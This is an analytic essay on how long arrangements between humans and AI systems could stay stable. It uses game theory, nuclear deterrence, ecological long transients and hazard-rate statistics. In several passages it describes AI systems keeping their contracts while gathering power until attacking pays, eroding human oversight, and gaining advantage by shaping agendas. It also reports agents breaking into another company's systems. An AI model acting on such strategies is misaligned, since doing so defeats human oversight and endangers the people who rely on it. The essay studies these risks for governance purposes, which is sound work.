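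In 1194 the Genoese began hiring an outsider, the podestà, to run the city for a year with his own soldiers. If one clan attacked another, he would join the defenders. The clans could believe this because he was paid at the end of his term, and a clan that had seized the city would have no reason to pay him. The arrangement restored order but undermined itself, because every clan kept arming in case it failed. It eventually failed after about 150 years, lasting from 1194 to 1350 according to notes on Greif's history of the city.

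In Venice, by contrast, the clans shared the profits of government, and each expected all the others to unite against any clan that tried to take over. The Venetians chose their head of state, the Doge, through a long series of committees, some picked by lot, which made the office hard to capture. Clans had little reason to arm, so the republic became sturdier with time. Two cities can't prove a general theory, and Greif and Laitin acknowledge that Venice probably began with more evenly matched clans and had a run of able leaders.

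A made-up example shows why such a decline is hard to see. Suppose cooperation is worth 90 to each clan, counting all its future benefits, and seizing the city is worth 60 but ends cooperation. If the value of seizing the city grows by 2 a year, it overtakes the value of cooperation in the sixteenth year. For fifteen years the clans behave the same way while their reason to cooperate weakens, so the end of cooperation looks sudden. Greif and Laitin add that people often keep to old habits after conditions change, because they haven't noticed the change or can't agree on what to do instead.

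Trade between humans and AIs could follow the same course. Salib and Goldstein describe how an AI might honour every contract while using the resources it earns under its new rights to become more powerful, until it would lose almost nothing by attacking. They suggest imposing legal duties on AIs, such as not improving their own abilities without human oversight and not buying weapons or political influence. This resembles Venice, where the rules reduced the reasons to arm. They also suggest that humans increase the harm they could do in a war, for example with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. This is closer to Genoa, where peace depended on every clan keeping up with its rivals. Legal duties look more durable, but they work only if humans can tell when an AI is breaking them.

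What each side knows about the decline also matters. In Greif and Laitin's model, if everyone fully understands that cooperation is undermining itself, cooperation never starts, for the same reason that trade fails when both sides know which round is the last. If nobody understands this, cooperation continues until it breaks. If only one side understands it, that side has little incentive to tell the other. This last case is the most worrying of the three because advanced AIs might well forecast better than people. But knowledge can also save an institution. The Genoese hired the podestà because they could see that their old system had failed.

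### Strategic stability

Nuclear strategists call a situation crisis-stable if neither side would gain by striking first, even when war seems likely, usually because each side would have enough weapons left to retaliate. They call a situation arms-race stable if neither side would gain much by building more or better weapons. They assess crisis stability by treating existing weapons and defences as fixed, and arms-race stability by considering how those would change. Either kind of stability can exist between intensely hostile sides.

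In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply this thinking to states competing to build advanced AI. They expect a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state came close to superintelligence, its rivals would have reason to sabotage the project, for example with a cyberattack. Each state would know this, so none would try to race ahead. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks. They think MAIM could discourage dangerous projects and prevent escalation "if carefully maintained".

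The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because under MAIM states threaten to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, whereas under nuclear deterrence they threaten to retaliate after an attack. Waiting until the rival had superintelligence might be too late. The threat therefore works only if states are willing to strike first, which crisis stability is supposed to discourage. In MAIM's favour, a cyberattack on a data centre need not kill anyone, and a government might tolerate one without going to war.

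*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but doubts that it would be stable for long. It accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, whereas a race would speed them up. But it argues that deterrence would not plausibly halt AI progress permanently and could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be "dangerously unstable". Stability therefore depends largely on how well states protect their data centres, which could change within a few years.

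### Attractor states and lock-in

Longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, need a stable state to last much longer than a few years. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, argues that some states of the world tend to last for an extremely long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest case. If people today can make the world more likely to enter a good state of this kind than a bad one, the effect will last. This is Greaves and MacAskill's reply to the objection that the effects of anything people do today will fade.

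Longtermists often use "attractor state" to mean a state that lasts once the world is in it. In mathematics, an attractor also draws in the states around it. Extinction fits the longtermist sense because an extinct population doesn't come back, even though a thriving one needn't drift towards extinction. Judging whether a state will last in this sense means accounting for everything that might happen, including wars, inventions and changes of heart, whereas a dynamical equilibrium assumes fixed conditions. This makes it very hard to show that any living society is in an attractor state.

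Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could make lock-in possible, meaning a state of affairs, good or bad, that has become very hard to reverse for a very long time. Human institutions drift because their members forget, change their minds and die. An institution run by AI systems could store an exact record of its goals, keep many copies and correct any that changed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could pursue those goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. They claim this would be technologically feasible, which doesn't make it likely or desirable.

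Such an institution would also be a stable equilibrium, since it would repair small errors in its goals. But a rule can be stable without being locked in. Compliance with a well-policed speed limit recovers each time somebody breaks it, yet parliament could repeal the limit next week.

### The senses compared

| Sense | What it requires | What it takes as fixed | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable equilibrium (dynamical) | The system returns after a small disturbance | The rule by which the system changes | The human share of decisions recovers after one company skips its approvals |
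| Nash equilibrium | No player gains by changing course alone | The players, options, pay-offs and other players' choices | Humans and AIs both trade, or both attack |
| Self-enforcing institution | Each person does best by going along with it | Quasi-parameters, such as wealth | Humans and AIs honour their contracts this year |
| Self-reinforcing institution | It becomes self-enforcing in a wider range of circumstances | Only conditions that the institution doesn't affect | Legal duties make AIs less able and less inclined to arm |
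| Crisis stability | Neither side gains by striking first | Existing weapons and defences | Rival states leave each other's data centres alone |
| Arms-race stability | Neither side gains much by building up | The available technology | Neither state gains by expanding its AI project |
| Attractor state (longtermist) | The world stays there for an extremely long time | Little beyond the laws of nature | Humanity is extinct |
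| Lock-in | Reversal is very hard for a very long time | Whatever protects the state of affairs from change | AI systems preserve one set of goals indefinitely |

Suppose two states each have a large AI project, and each could disable the other's with a cyberattack. Neither gains by racing ahead alone, because the other would sabotage the attempt, so mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium. But both have reasons to improve their security, if only to keep out thieves, and over fifteen years this makes sabotage less and less reliable. Restraint remains a Nash equilibrium for most of that time, even though the states' security improvements are undermining it. Once cyberattacks no longer work, a state that has fallen behind has to choose between firing missiles and letting its rival win. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing to keep their data centres vulnerable, but they would have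 to agree while sabotage still worked.

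## How an arrangement that is not a stable equilibrium can last for decades

The two states in that example might leave each other's data centres alone for fifteen years. A critic could correctly call their restraint unstable throughout, but nobody could predict from that alone when it will end. At least four mechanisms can make such an arrangement last, and different factors determine how long it lasts under each. Most practical knowledge of these mechanisms comes from ecology, where populations sometimes look settled for thirty years and then change within two or three.

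### Transient and metastable states in ecology

Ecologists traditionally modelled where a population would end up if nothing interfered. Hastings, Abbott and colleagues argued in *Transient phenomena in ecology* (2018) that this is often the wrong thing to study, because many populations take so long to get there. They defined a long transient as a pattern that lasts a long time and looks stable but isn't, then changes to another pattern in much less time than it lasted. Their examples include voles in Europe (about 30 years), fish off Canada's east coast (20 years) and Dungeness crabs on the American west coast (45 years). A long transient can end suddenly without any change in the environment, or because of a change that happened long before.

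A grassland in Minnesota shows how hard it can be to tell a stable equilibrium from a slow transient. At the Cedar Creek reserve, experimenters added nitrogen to the soil for several years, and two European species displaced a diverse mix of native grasses. After the experimenters stopped, the soil returned to its original low level of nitrogen, but the European species stayed dominant for decades. *Management implications of long transients in ecological systems* (Francis, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) gives two possible explanations, both consistent with those decades of observation. The new state may be stable even in poor soil, in which case the native grasses won't return unless somebody intervenes. Or it may be a very slow transient, in which case they will return on their own.

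A transient state is always changing into something else, even if too slowly for anyone to notice. A metastable state stays where it is until a large enough shock dislodges it, and would be an ordinary stable equilibrium if such shocks never came. *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems* (2026) treats the two terms as synonyms, but they call for different responses. People who want to preserve a transient state have to keep acting, while those who want to preserve a metastable one can leave it alone in quiet years and prepare for large shocks.

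### Slow departure from an unstable equilibrium

In the one-variable model of the human share of decisions, a society at 0.41 moves away from the unstable equilibrium at 0.4, but slowly at first, because near the equilibrium the speed is proportional to the distance. The distance therefore grows like money at compound interest. If λ is the growth rate, δ is the starting distance and d is the distance at which people would agree that the society has left, the time this takes is about

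T ≈ (1/λ) ln(d/δ).

In the model, λ is 0.24. The human share takes about 12 units of time to rise from 0.41 to 0.60, and about 14 to fall from 0.39 to 0.20. A society that starts at 0.4001, a hundred times closer to the equilibrium at 0.40, takes about 31 units to reach 0.60. During the first 19, its human share rises by less than one percentage point, so almost anyone would think it had settled.

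A unit of time in the model might be a month or a decade, so we can't use the model to estimate how many years any real arrangement would last. It does show that a system can take a long time to leave an unstable equilibrium.

Because of the logarithm, balancing more carefully gains little time. To make the 12 units last ten times as long, a society would have to start hundreds of billions of times closer to the equilibrium, and the first small shock would undo the effort. Reducing λ works far better. A law that pushes the human share back with half the strength needed to make 0.4 stable doesn't stabilize it, but the move from 0.41 to 0.60 then takes about 24 units instead of 12. Failing to make shared control stable is therefore not enough reason to reject a law.

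All this can also apply to a society that does not start near the equilibrium. With more than one variable, an unstable equilibrium can be a saddle, which attracts the system from some directions and repels it in others. A marble rolling down from the front of a horse's saddle slows in the middle before it falls off the side. Hastings and colleagues call this slow passage a crawl-by. Morozov, Abbott and colleagues (2020) noted in *Long transients in ecology* that systems can come close to a saddle from a wide range of starting points. Some laboratory colonies of flour beetles kept a nearly constant population for about seventy weeks before it began to swing widely, apparently because they had started on a path that led near a saddle. Other colonies with similar starting numbers had no such quiet period.

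Something similar could happen between humans and AI systems. Suppose that within a year of a crisis they settle their open disputes by dividing authority evenly, because any open attempt to take more meets immediate resistance. But AI systems draft the agenda for each meeting, which gives them a small advantage that grows by a few per cent a year. The division could look settled for decades because this advantage is a much weaker force than the resistance that established the division.

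### The trace of a vanished equilibrium

A system can also linger where an equilibrium used to be. Mathematicians call this trace a ghost. The standard example is

dx/dt = μ + x².

Let x measure how far human oversight of AI has eroded, with negative values for strong oversight and positive values for weak oversight, and suppose x changes at the rate μ + x². If μ is negative, there is a stable equilibrium at −√(−μ) and an unstable one at +√(−μ). As μ rises, the two equilibria move toward each other and meet when μ is zero. Above zero there is no equilibrium, but if μ is only slightly positive, oversight erodes very slowly near x = 0, where the rate is μ.

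Crossing a small distance dx takes a time of dx/(μ + x²). Adding up these times over the whole range of x gives

T = π/√μ.

This is about 31 units of time when μ is 0.01 and 314 when μ is 0.0001. In the first case, the system spends about 29 of its 31 units between x = −1 and x = 1, then passes through all values above 1 in a single unit. The slow part looks like a settled arrangement, and the fast part like a sudden collapse.

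Hastings and colleagues cite about seventy shallow lakes in the Netherlands. A temporary fall in water levels had encouraged plants to grow, which kept the water clear. When the levels rose again, clear water was no longer a stable state. Some lakes turned cloudy at once, but others stayed clear for more than four years. Morozov and colleagues describe the same effect in a model of oxygen in the ocean. Just past the tipping point, the oxygen level stayed within 10% of its former equilibrium from about time 30 to time 300, then fell quickly to zero. They warn that anyone who monitored such a system too briefly could think it safe.

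The same could happen in hospitals. Suppose they keep doctors in charge of diagnosis because patients insist on it and insurers charge hospitals less for it. One year AI improves enough that dropping the doctors saves a hospital slightly more than it costs. The arrangement is no longer an equilibrium, but the gain is so small that few hospitals bother to change. Over the next twenty years a few doctors leave and nobody replaces them. Once patients are used to this and insurers have changed their prices, the remaining hospitals drop their doctors within two years. An inquiry into those two years would not find the cause, because the decisive change came two decades earlier.

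*Synthetic soil crusts against green-desert transitions* notes that long transients of this kind typically occur in systems with strong feedbacks, such as cooperation. People often support human institutions because others do, which is a reason to expect long transients there too. Random shocks make the duration less certain, because they can push the system out of the slow region early or repeatedly push it back in.

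### Escape from a metastable state by chance

A marble at the bottom of a bowl stays there even if someone keeps shaking the bowl gently. Eventually, though, several shakes in the same direction will carry it over the rim. The physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out how long this takes on average:

T ≈ C exp(ΔU/D).

Here ΔU is the height of the barrier, D is the strength of the random shocks, and C is a factor that usually matters much less than the exponential. Raising ΔU/D from 3 to 6 multiplies the expected time by e³, or about 20, so an arrangement that would have lasted five years on average would last about a hundred. D grows with the square of the size of the shocks, so shocks 41% larger would double D and reduce the average from a hundred years to five.

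In the version of the model where people enforce the law that protects shared human–AI control, suppose the law's strength, k, is 0.8 and random shocks typically leave the human share about four percentage points away from 40%. The ratio of barrier to noise is then about 3. If the legislature strengthens the law to 0.9, the point of no return falls from 20% to 10%, the ratio rises to about 8, and the arrangement's expected lifetime increases roughly two-hundredfold. So a modest improvement in people's ability to recover from trouble may be very valuable, even if it never makes the arrangement permanent.

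However, Kramers' formula assumes a steady supply of small, independent shocks, while history also includes large ones such as wars and pandemics. If a single event can push society over the barrier, the expected time until the arrangement ends is the average wait for such an event. Suppose a major war would cause governments to suspend human approval of AI decisions, and by the time it ended nobody would remember how to review them. If such wars come every sixty years on average, shared control lasts about sixty years on average, however well it recovers from scandals and budget cuts. A higher barrier would then help only by reducing the number of events large enough to push society over it.

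### Slow drift of conditions

In the fourth mechanism, the arrangement is a stable equilibrium at every moment, but the conditions that support it are slowly changing. Greif and Laitin's quasi-parameters, such as the wealth of Genoa, changed in this way. If μ₀ is the present value of a condition, μ_c is the value at which the equilibrium disappears and r is the rate of change, the time left is about

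T ≈ (μ_c − μ₀)/r.

In the equation for the ghost, the equilibrium disappears when μ reaches 0, which takes fifty years if μ starts at −0.5 and rises by 0.01 a year.

Suppose human judges can overturn AI systems' rulings, and do so effectively as long as they can follow the reasoning. After each scandal the judges assert themselves and the courts recover. But every year the cases get slightly harder for people to follow. A political scientist who studied the courts in any one year would correctly report a stable equilibrium.

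After μ passes the threshold, a ghost of the equilibrium remains and slows the collapse of oversight, which takes about eleven more years in the example. If people brought μ back below zero early enough in those years, perhaps by requiring AI systems to give simpler explanations, the stable equilibrium would reappear and oversight would return to it. Later, the same measure would not restore oversight, because oversight would already have eroded past the unstable equilibrium that reappears with the stable one.

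Hastings and colleagues left drifting outside conditions out of their classification but included systems with a slow variable of their own. For example, spruce budworms breed much faster than the fir trees they eat can grow, so slow changes in the foliage lead to sudden outbreaks of budworm, in a pattern lasting about fifty years. They point out that a slow change can count as internal or external depending on where one draws the boundary of the system. The same is true of AI capability. An agreement that covers only how people use AI has no control over the rate of progress, but one that also limits computing power can slow the drift, and halving the drift rate r doubles the time left.

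### Which endings give warning

| Mechanism | Expected duration | What would make it last ten times as long | Warning before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow departure | (1/λ) ln(d/δ) | A growth rate λ one-tenth as large | Small deviations grow instead of fading |
| Ghost | π/√μ | A μ one-hundredth as large | Little; slow movement in one direction, then a sudden change |
| Escape by chance | C exp(ΔU/D) | A ratio ΔU/D higher by about 2.3 | Usually none |
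| Slow drift | (μ_c − μ₀)/r | A drift one-tenth as fast | Recovery from disturbances gets slower |

Slow drift gives the clearest warning. In the judges' case, the courts initially need about eight months to recover from most of a disturbance. After twenty-five years they need a year, and just before the equilibrium disappears they need five. Anyone who kept records of how quickly the courts recovered from scandals could see the trend. A slow departure also leaves evidence, but at first the deviations are tiny and easy to mistake for noise.

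A system slows down as it approaches a ghost, the place where an equilibrium used to be, just as it would if the equilibrium were still there. Most of the evidence therefore wrongly suggests that the equilibrium still exists. The evidence is even more misleading for a metastable state, which a system leaves by chance, because the system behaves the same just before it leaves as it did at the start.

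Ecologists have tried to predict when long transients will end, with mixed results. Hastings and colleagues concede that existing methods can miss an approaching shift or raise costly false alarms. Francis and colleagues add that warnings based on critical thresholds in the environment don't apply to long transients, which can end while the environment stays the same. *A model free method of predicting transient dynamics in anaerobic digestion* proposes a way to predict the end of a transient phase, but the method needs historical data or a complete control run. Humans have never lived with superintelligence, so neither exists for predicting when an arrangement with it would end.

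### What ecologists advise managers to do

Francis and colleagues recommend that managers ask from the start whether the state they see might be a transient, and test each plan against both possibilities. They illustrate the consequences of a wrong guess with a simulated invasion. A native species appears dominant, but the system is moving slowly past a saddle point while an invader establishes itself. Removing the invader occasionally keeps the system near the saddle point. Adding more of the native species requires much more frequent action and works much worse. Managers who believed the native species' position was stable would expect all the options to perform about equally well, and would probably choose the cheapest.

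The comparable mistake in AI governance would be to support what people want to protect without addressing what is displacing it. For example, a government might subsidise jobs for human reviewers but leave in place the incentives that lead firms to avoid review.

Francis and colleagues' second recommendation is to monitor for longer and to track more than the species of interest. Cutting phosphorus pollution worked in all eight European and American lakes where it was tried, but the lakes took between five and thirty years to respond, so a manager who gave up after four years would have abandoned a successful policy. In their simulations, managers check a lake every five years and cut pollution further if it hasn't recovered. Lakes recover sooner when the cuts are larger.

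They also think that managers may reasonably choose to maintain a transient for as long as they want. At Lake Christina in Minnesota, managers removed fish that eat plankton, and the water stayed clear for up to ten years. It always turned cloudy again, and cloudy water now seems to be the lake's only stable state, so the lake is clear only because people keep intervening. Shared control might likewise need renewed effort every decade and never become self-sustaining. That would be a serious drawback, but it wouldn't prove that shared control is impossible.

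Francis and colleagues call their work a small step towards practical guidance, and much of their evidence comes from models. A society is also harder to study than a lake, because ecologists could compare seventy lakes, while shared control can be tried in only one world.

The word "long" is also harder to apply when human and AI generations differ so much in length. Ecologists usually measure transients in generations, and Francis and colleagues count one as long if it lasts for roughly dozens of them. Eighty years is about three human generations, but it is eighty AI generations if developers replace their systems every year. An arrangement could therefore be short in human generations and long in AI generations, which would give the AI side far more chances to change than the human side.

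### What happens when people foresee the end

The biggest difference from lakes is that people read forecasts and act on what they expect, which can hasten or delay the arrangement's end.

An arrangement that people expect to end can end early even if nobody is hostile to it. Suppose everyone expects human review of AI decisions to end in 2060, and a reviewer needs twenty years of work to repay the cost of training. After 2040, nobody has a financial reason to start training. Nobody replaces the reviewers who retire, and review may collapse well before 2060. A government could prevent this by paying for the training or guaranteeing later employment, but only if it saw the problem in time.

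The strongest objection to relying on a long transition is that people, unlike the variables in a mathematical model, may end an arrangement as soon as they can work out when it would otherwise end. Hostility makes this problem worse. A government that defends a fixed exchange rate by spending its foreign reserves may face a rush to sell its currency long before the reserves run out, because no investor wants to be the last to sell. Salib and Goldstein's trading game unravels for a similar reason when both sides know which round is the last.

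But the objection applies most strongly to slow drift, because people can measure the trend and estimate when the equilibrium will disappear. This provides the best warning of any mechanism, but it also makes an early attack easiest to plan. The objection applies less to escape by chance, which has no known end date from which cooperation must unravel backwards. If a fatal shock is equally likely in every year, an AI has no more reason to attack in year forty than in year one, though a high enough risk would still make attacking worthwhile from the beginning.

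A ghost ends at a time that is fixed in principle but hard to work out. If the best estimate of μ is 0.01 but the true value could be between 0.005 and 0.02, the passage could take anywhere from 22 to 44 units. Two rivals who don't know how long it will take may both prefer to keep cooperating, so their ignorance might protect the arrangement. But it would also leave people less able to prepare for what follows, and it wouldn't protect the arrangement if the AI systems could estimate μ much better than the humans.

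Foresight can also prolong an arrangement. In another of Francis and colleagues' simulations, anglers fish a lake where young fish shelter among fallen trees. Houses on the shore reduce the supply of fallen wood, which takes decades to recover. Under a fixed catch limit, the fish population can collapse and take a long time to come back. Both the fish and the anglers stay if managers adjust the limit as the fish and the wood change. The simulated managers have no interest in a collapse, but in an arrangement between humans and AI, some of the people or AI systems that set the limits might expect to gain when the arrangement ended.

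A known end date doesn't always lead to early conflict, either. Tenants know when their lease runs out, but few wreck the house in the final month, because they want their deposit back and could still be sued. The unravelling argument holds only if the parties have nothing to lose in the last round. Humans and AIs who agreed on a fifty-year arrangement would therefore need something that outlasted it, such as assets that a third party returned only to those who had kept the agreement, or a successor arrangement that both sides preferred to a fight. The third party would have to be strong enough in year fifty to hold on to the assets.

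## Stable for how long, and how one could tell

Whether fifty years is long or short for an agreement between humans and AIs depends on what people want from it. The same is true of calling a diamond stable. At surface pressure, graphite is the stable form of carbon and diamond is only metastable, so a chemist can say that diamonds don't last, while a jeweller can call the stone stable because nobody will own it long enough to see it change.

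The claim "this arrangement is stable" is incomplete unless the speaker names a period and says how likely the arrangement is to last that long. For example, people could argue about whether shared control has a 90% chance of lasting thirty years. Two people who disagree about whether shared control is "stable" might even both accept that estimate.

### Four clocks

Institutions need time to notice a problem, agree on a remedy and put it into effect. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain refrigerants could destroy the ozone layer, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to phase them out, thirteen years later. The EU's AI Act came into force forty months after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. Companies can move faster. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports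 that the company's documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, and that the growth picked up significantly after the company responded to the incident. An arrangement that lasts five years may therefore give a company several chances to correct its course but give a group of governments none.

A second timescale for judging stability is a human life, which lasts about eighty years in rich countries. People who choose a career, have a child or save for a pension rely on arrangements that have to hold for decades. If shared control lasted thirty years, a woman who was forty at the start would be retired by the time it ended, but her newborn daughter would be only thirty and would have to live with whatever came next.

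AI progress is much faster. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks it by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI system's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to complete tasks at which METR would expect the system to succeed half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on the original plot as four months. At that rate, the time horizon would double thirty times in a decade, growing about a billionfold.

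This is not a forecast. METR considered measurements above sixteen hours unreliable with the tests it was using in May 2026. After thirty doublings, a sixteen-hour task would become one that takes a person more than eight million working years, and the measure would have lost its meaning long before that. But the number of doublings shows how often the AI side of an arrangement might change substantially while the human side is still responding. For a law that took as long as the AI Act, there would be ten doublings.

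The number of doublings in a decade depends on which measurements one uses. In January, METR (2026) reported that task length had doubled about every 196 days across its whole series of models, and every 131 days for those since 2023. At those rates, a decade would hold roughly 19 or 28 doublings. The pace may also be increasing. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that AI development there, judged by test scores, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. If the doubling time for task length halved too, a decade would hold nearly sixty doublings.

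In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that AI is improving much more slowly at real work than benchmarks suggest. Using figures the companies published, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are more than thirty times longer. He adds that the OpenAI figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict.

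At a lower standard of success, however, OpenAI's figures show rapid growth. In March its agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. If the tasks were otherwise comparable, the length of task that agents could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. The relevant standard depends on the decision. If a person will check the work, a company might let AI attempt it even if the AI fails half the time, but a bank that let AI approve loans alone would want a success rate far above 80%.

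Progress also varies with the kind of work. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Humans might therefore keep making decisions that need judgement for longer than they keep programming. In METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, so people may become less sure how fast they are improving.

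The longest timescale for judging stability is the very long future. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and a human lifetime of eighty years is less than a ten-thousandth of that. On this scale, an arrangement between humans and AI could last a lifetime and still matter mainly for what it led to.

### An era both brief and long

The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an era that would be short in calendar time but long for the ems living in it. An em is a copy of a particular human brain that runs as software. Hanson supposes that people learn to make ems before they find another way to build AI as capable as a human, and that ems then take over nearly all work. He expects the era to last perhaps a year or two before something else replaces it, and a typical em to think about a thousand times as fast as a human. An em running at that speed for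 two calendar years would experience two thousand years.

In two thousand years, about the time since the Emperor Augustus, ems could found institutions, watch them decay and reform them many times. A human parliament that needed forty months to pass a law would not pass its first law about ems before the era ended. Ems would also experience the era at different speeds. Hanson expects retired ems to run more slowly, because slow minds are cheaper, and an em that retired to human speed at the start would experience the whole era as two years.

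Hanson's speeds are assumptions about a technology that nobody has, and the AI systems of 2026 are not copies of brains. But METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. If AI systems became a thousand times faster than humans, they would have the equivalent of thirty thousand years to reconsider a thirty-year promise to keep the peace. Estimates of how long an arrangement will last should therefore specify whether they count time as humans or AI systems experience it.

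### From hazard rates to lifetimes

Let λ now stand for the hazard rate, the chance per year that an arrangement ends, given that it has lasted so far. If λ stays constant, the chance that the arrangement lasts at least t years is

S(t) = exp(−λt).

The reasoning is the same as for a radioactive substance, which loses a fixed fraction of what remains in each period.

| Hazard rate | Average lifetime | Chance of lasting 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
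|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 100 years | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 5% a year | 20 years | 61% | 22% | 0.7% |
| 10% a year | 10 years | 37% | 5% | 0.005% |

If an arrangement has a 5% chance of failing each year, it will probably last a decade but will almost certainly fail within a century. People could truthfully say that it is likely to hold or that it is bound to fail, depending on the period they have in mind. A forecast that a deal to slow AI down would collapse is therefore hard to use unless it includes a rate or a date. The claim that shared control has a 90% chance of lasting thirty years is demanding, because it requires an annual chance of failure of no more than about 0.35%.

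The hazard may depend on AI progress rather than on elapsed time. Suppose that each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete carries about a 2% chance of ending shared control, because it gives companies a reason to drop another human check. With a doubling every four months, the hazard rate is about 6% a year, and shared control has a 55% chance of lasting a decade. If each doubling took two years, the chance would be 90%. Slower progress would only postpone the risk in this example, unless people used the extra time to make each doubling less dangerous. If the danger came from wars or elections instead, the speed of AI progress would make no difference.

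### What a quiet record can prove

A hazard rate has to be inferred, usually from the sole fact that an arrangement has lasted T years so far. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, the chance of lasting that long is exp(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. The 95% upper bound on λ is therefore about 3/T, since any higher rate would have made survival for T years less than 5% likely.

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. By 2026 that record was 81 years long, which puts an upper bound of 3/81, or about 3.7%, on the annual chance of such use. The true figure may be far lower, but the record alone can't rule out 3.7%, at which the nuclear peace would have only a one-in-three chance of lasting another thirty years. To bring the bound down to 1%, the peace would have to last until 2245.

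A record of T quiet years is weak evidence that the next T years will also be quiet, however large T is. At the upper bound on the hazard rate, the chance of another T quiet years is 5%. A less pessimistic method, which treats every hazard rate as equally plausible beforehand, puts the chance at 50%. Neither method justifies concluding from 81 quiet years that the arrangement will last for centuries.

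The calculation also assumes a constant hazard rate. If the rate changed, 3/T is an upper bound only on its past average. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon was one in three, the thirteen days of the crisis carried as much risk as eleven years at the upper bound. The past average is also a poor guide to the next decade, in which more states might have nuclear weapons or the current nuclear states might stop talking to each other.

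Survivorship bias weakens the evidence further. If a nuclear war would have killed nearly everyone, almost anyone alive to examine the record will find no such war in it, however high the risk was. This matters less for the use of a single weapon, which most people would have survived. The bias also affects which examples people choose. They cite the nuclear peace because it has lasted, and seldom mention the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships and had lapsed by the end of 1936. A fairer estimate would start from a list of comparable agreements, drawn up before anyone checked which had survived.

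The record of humans living with AI is too short to be of much use. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and four years without a loss of human control would give an upper bound of 75% on the annual chance of such a loss. Even that bound comes from experience with AI far weaker than superintelligence.

Counting many smaller arrangements can help if they are independent. If a hundred independent hospitals kept doctors in charge of AI diagnosis for four years and none stopped, they would have four hundred hospital-years between them, and the upper bound on each hospital's chance of stopping would be 0.75% a year. But if the hospitals all rent the same AI model or depend on the same insurer, one change could end the arrangement everywhere, and their combined record would be little better evidence than one hospital's.

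### Critical slowing down

People could learn more by watching how an arrangement behaves while it lasts. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) accepted that it is extremely difficult to predict a tipping point before a system reaches it. But they reported growing evidence of generic warning signals in a wide class of systems, including ecosystems, financial markets and the climate. The best known is critical slowing down, which the courts showed when they recovered more and more slowly from disturbances as their stable equilibrium came closer to disappearing.

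Nobody has to wait for a scandal to detect this, because small disturbances happen all the time. Let y be the distance from equilibrium in one month. Suppose that a fraction ρ of it remains the next month, when a new random shock arrives:

y(next month) = ρ · y(this month) + shock.

The fraction ρ is also the correlation between y in one month and y in the next. If the shocks have variance σ², the variance of y is σ²/(1 − ρ²). When ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance of y rises from about 1.3σ² to 5.3σ², so the typical swing doubles even though the shocks are no larger. An observer would see wider swings, and each month would look more like the one before.

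*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment on a whole lake. Over three years, researchers gradually added top predators to destabilise the food web and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. But the food web was already reorganising when they appeared, so the experiment doesn't establish that a manager who saw them could still have prevented the change.

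*Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues, 2008) examined eight ancient climate shifts and found slowing before all of them. That is good evidence that slowing often precedes abrupt change. But the study covered only periods that ended in a shift, so it doesn't show how often the climate slowed down and then recovered.

Critical slowing down gives no warning when a system leaves a metastable state by chance, including when a sudden war pushes it out. Wider swings can also be a false alarm, because they may only reflect larger shocks.

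Even when the signal is real, detecting it takes a lot of data. An observer needs about 130 monthly figures from each period to tell a ρ of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with reasonable confidence. Each period would then last nearly eleven years, or more than thirty AI doublings at four months each. Daily figures would not help much, because days within one slow recovery mostly repeat the same information. If AI could transform the conditions within two years, and institutions took one year to recover from a scandal, the arrangement might end before anyone could see a trend.

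It is also hard to know how much slowing is too much. *Just Before Collapse* (Kloor, 2009) quotes Scheffer and colleagues, who observe that people may discover the thresholds in systems whose transitions they can watch repeatedly, such as lakes. For superintelligence, people could at best learn from smaller failures in particular companies or professions.

### What people could measure

Some companies already measure how much work AI does without help. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded alone in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs, 35% of attempts to launch them and 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that run its models. Such figures show which work humans could soon stop doing, but an early warning requires knowing whether human involvement would recover after a disturbance, which the figures don't measure.

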